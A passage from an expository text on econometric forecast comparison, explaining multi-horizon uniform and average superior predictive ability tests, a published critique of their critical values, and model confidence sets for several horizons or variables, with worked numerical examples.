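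$$t_{\text{uniform}}=\min_{h}\frac{\bar d^{\,h}}{\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar d^{\,h})},$$

where $\bar d^{\,h}$ is the average loss differential at horizon $h$. Suppose C trails A as follows, and that the three estimated gaps have correlations of one half:

| | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average loss | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.125 |
| Standard error | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| DM statistic | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

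The average gap is 0.168, with a standard error of 0.083, so the statistic for average superiority is 2.02, which exceeds the one-sided critical value of 1.645. The statistic for uniform superiority is 1.0, and whether that test rejects depends on how the evaluator chooses the critical value.

Quaedvlieg obtains the critical value from a block bootstrap that assumes equal expected losses at all horizons. Three statistics are rarely all large by chance, so the critical value here is only about 0.84, and his test supports the conclusion that A is better at every horizon. With many horizons, the critical value can even be negative.

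Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, show that this test rejects far too often. The null hypothesis is that there is at least one horizon at which A is not better, which includes the case where the models tie at twelve months and A is far better at the other two. The twelve-month statistic is then almost always the smallest, and it exceeds 0.84 by chance in 20% of samples. Monschang and colleagues prove that the correct critical value is the ordinary 1.645. A claim that requires every test to reject needs no correction for the number of tests, as with a model that must beat every rival. With that value, the evaluator in the example can't conclude that A is better at every horizon.

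In Quaedvlieg's own simulations, his 5% test found uniform superiority in up to 20% of samples when one model was worse at the first horizon and better at all the others. He attributed this to the difficulty of telling a small disadvantage from random variation.

His application compares two ways of forecasting 170 monthly US economic series at long horizons. An iterated forecast applies a one-month model repeatedly, while a direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon. Single-horizon tests gave unstable results. With four lags, they favoured iterated forecasts for almost half of the series at 19 months but only about 30% at 20 months. Over horizons of up to 24 months, the iterated forecasts had significant average superiority for 50% to 70% of the series and uniform superiority for about 20%.

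The objection does not affect the results for average superiority, but the 20% is probably too high. Monschang and colleagues retested four series that Quaedvlieg had discussed in detail. With the critical value of 1.645, two of them showed significant superiority only when the test covered a single horizon of two months, and the other two never did. For one of these, an employment series, they also take a negative statistic as a sign that direct forecasts are superior, but a negative minimum means only that the direct forecasts did better at one or more horizons. Quaedvlieg reports that the iterated forecasts were significantly better at 13 consecutive horizons.

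The corrected test is valid but hard to pass. It becomes more conservative when the models tie at several horizons, and a long list of horizons usually contains at least one close result. Testing for average superiority will often be more practical, as long as the evaluator can justify the weights.

Quaedvlieg also extends the model confidence set to uniform superiority. Since each pair of models has its own critical value, each step removes the model whose statistic exceeds its critical value by the most. This requires a second bootstrap inside the first, and he conjectures that the method is valid but does not prove it. The set is meant to contain every model that no single rival beats at all horizons, so a model that is worse at 23 horizons and slightly better at one still belongs. The procedure probably drops such models too often, because the critical values come from the same bootstrap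 as before.

Using more horizons can make the set much smaller. In a simulation in the 2018 draft of Quaedvlieg's article, with ten models and 250 periods, the 80% set kept an average of 4.2 of the nine inferior models with one horizon and 1.5 with five. Some of that reduction was spurious, because when all ten models were equally good, the set with 20 horizons contained them all in only 55% of samples instead of the intended 80%. The published version uses a different bootstrap and reports coverage close to 80%.

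### Several variables at once

Richard extends the model confidence set to models that predict several variables, such as the returns on many share portfolios. The equivalence test checks whether all models have the same expected loss for every variable, using either of two statistics. The supremum t statistic is the largest DM statistic over all pairs of models and all variables. The Hotelling statistic combines the loss differences for all variables into one sum of squares that accounts for the correlations between them.

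Suppose A and C are the only models and there are three variables with uncorrelated gaps. If the DM statistics are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, their sum of squares is 10.9, above the 5% critical value of 7.8, so the Hotelling test rejects equal accuracy. The supremum test does not, because the largest statistic is below its critical value of 2.39. If the statistics are 2.6, 0 and 0, the sum of squares is 6.8 and only the supremum test rejects. As with the quadratic test of many models, the Hotelling statistic is better at detecting several moderate differences, and the supremum statistic at detecting one large one. The supremum statistic also works when there are more variables than periods.

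As written, the Hotelling statistic is high for any model far from the average, including one that is much better, because squaring discards the sign. The software therefore has to check the direction of the difference before the loop removes a model. Richard's program presumably does this, since his simulations with ten models and five variables gave the expected coverage.

A harder problem is defining "best" for several variables. In Richard's definition, a model belongs to the best set only if no rival has a lower expected loss for any variable. If A is best for inflation and B for unemployment, the best set may be empty, but the elimination loop always leaves at least one model. With the supremum statistic, the loop can also remove a model that is best for nine variables because it is clearly worse for the tenth.

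This affects how to interpret Richard's application, which compares 14 models of share returns on monthly data from 1972 to 2013. Out of sample, the set never contained more than one model, whereas in sample it often contained several. The set never included the model that uses only the overall market return. The one model in the set may not be the best for every portfolio. An investor who cares about total error could instead average each model's losses across the portfolios, with weights chosen in advance, and build an ordinary model confidence set from these averages.
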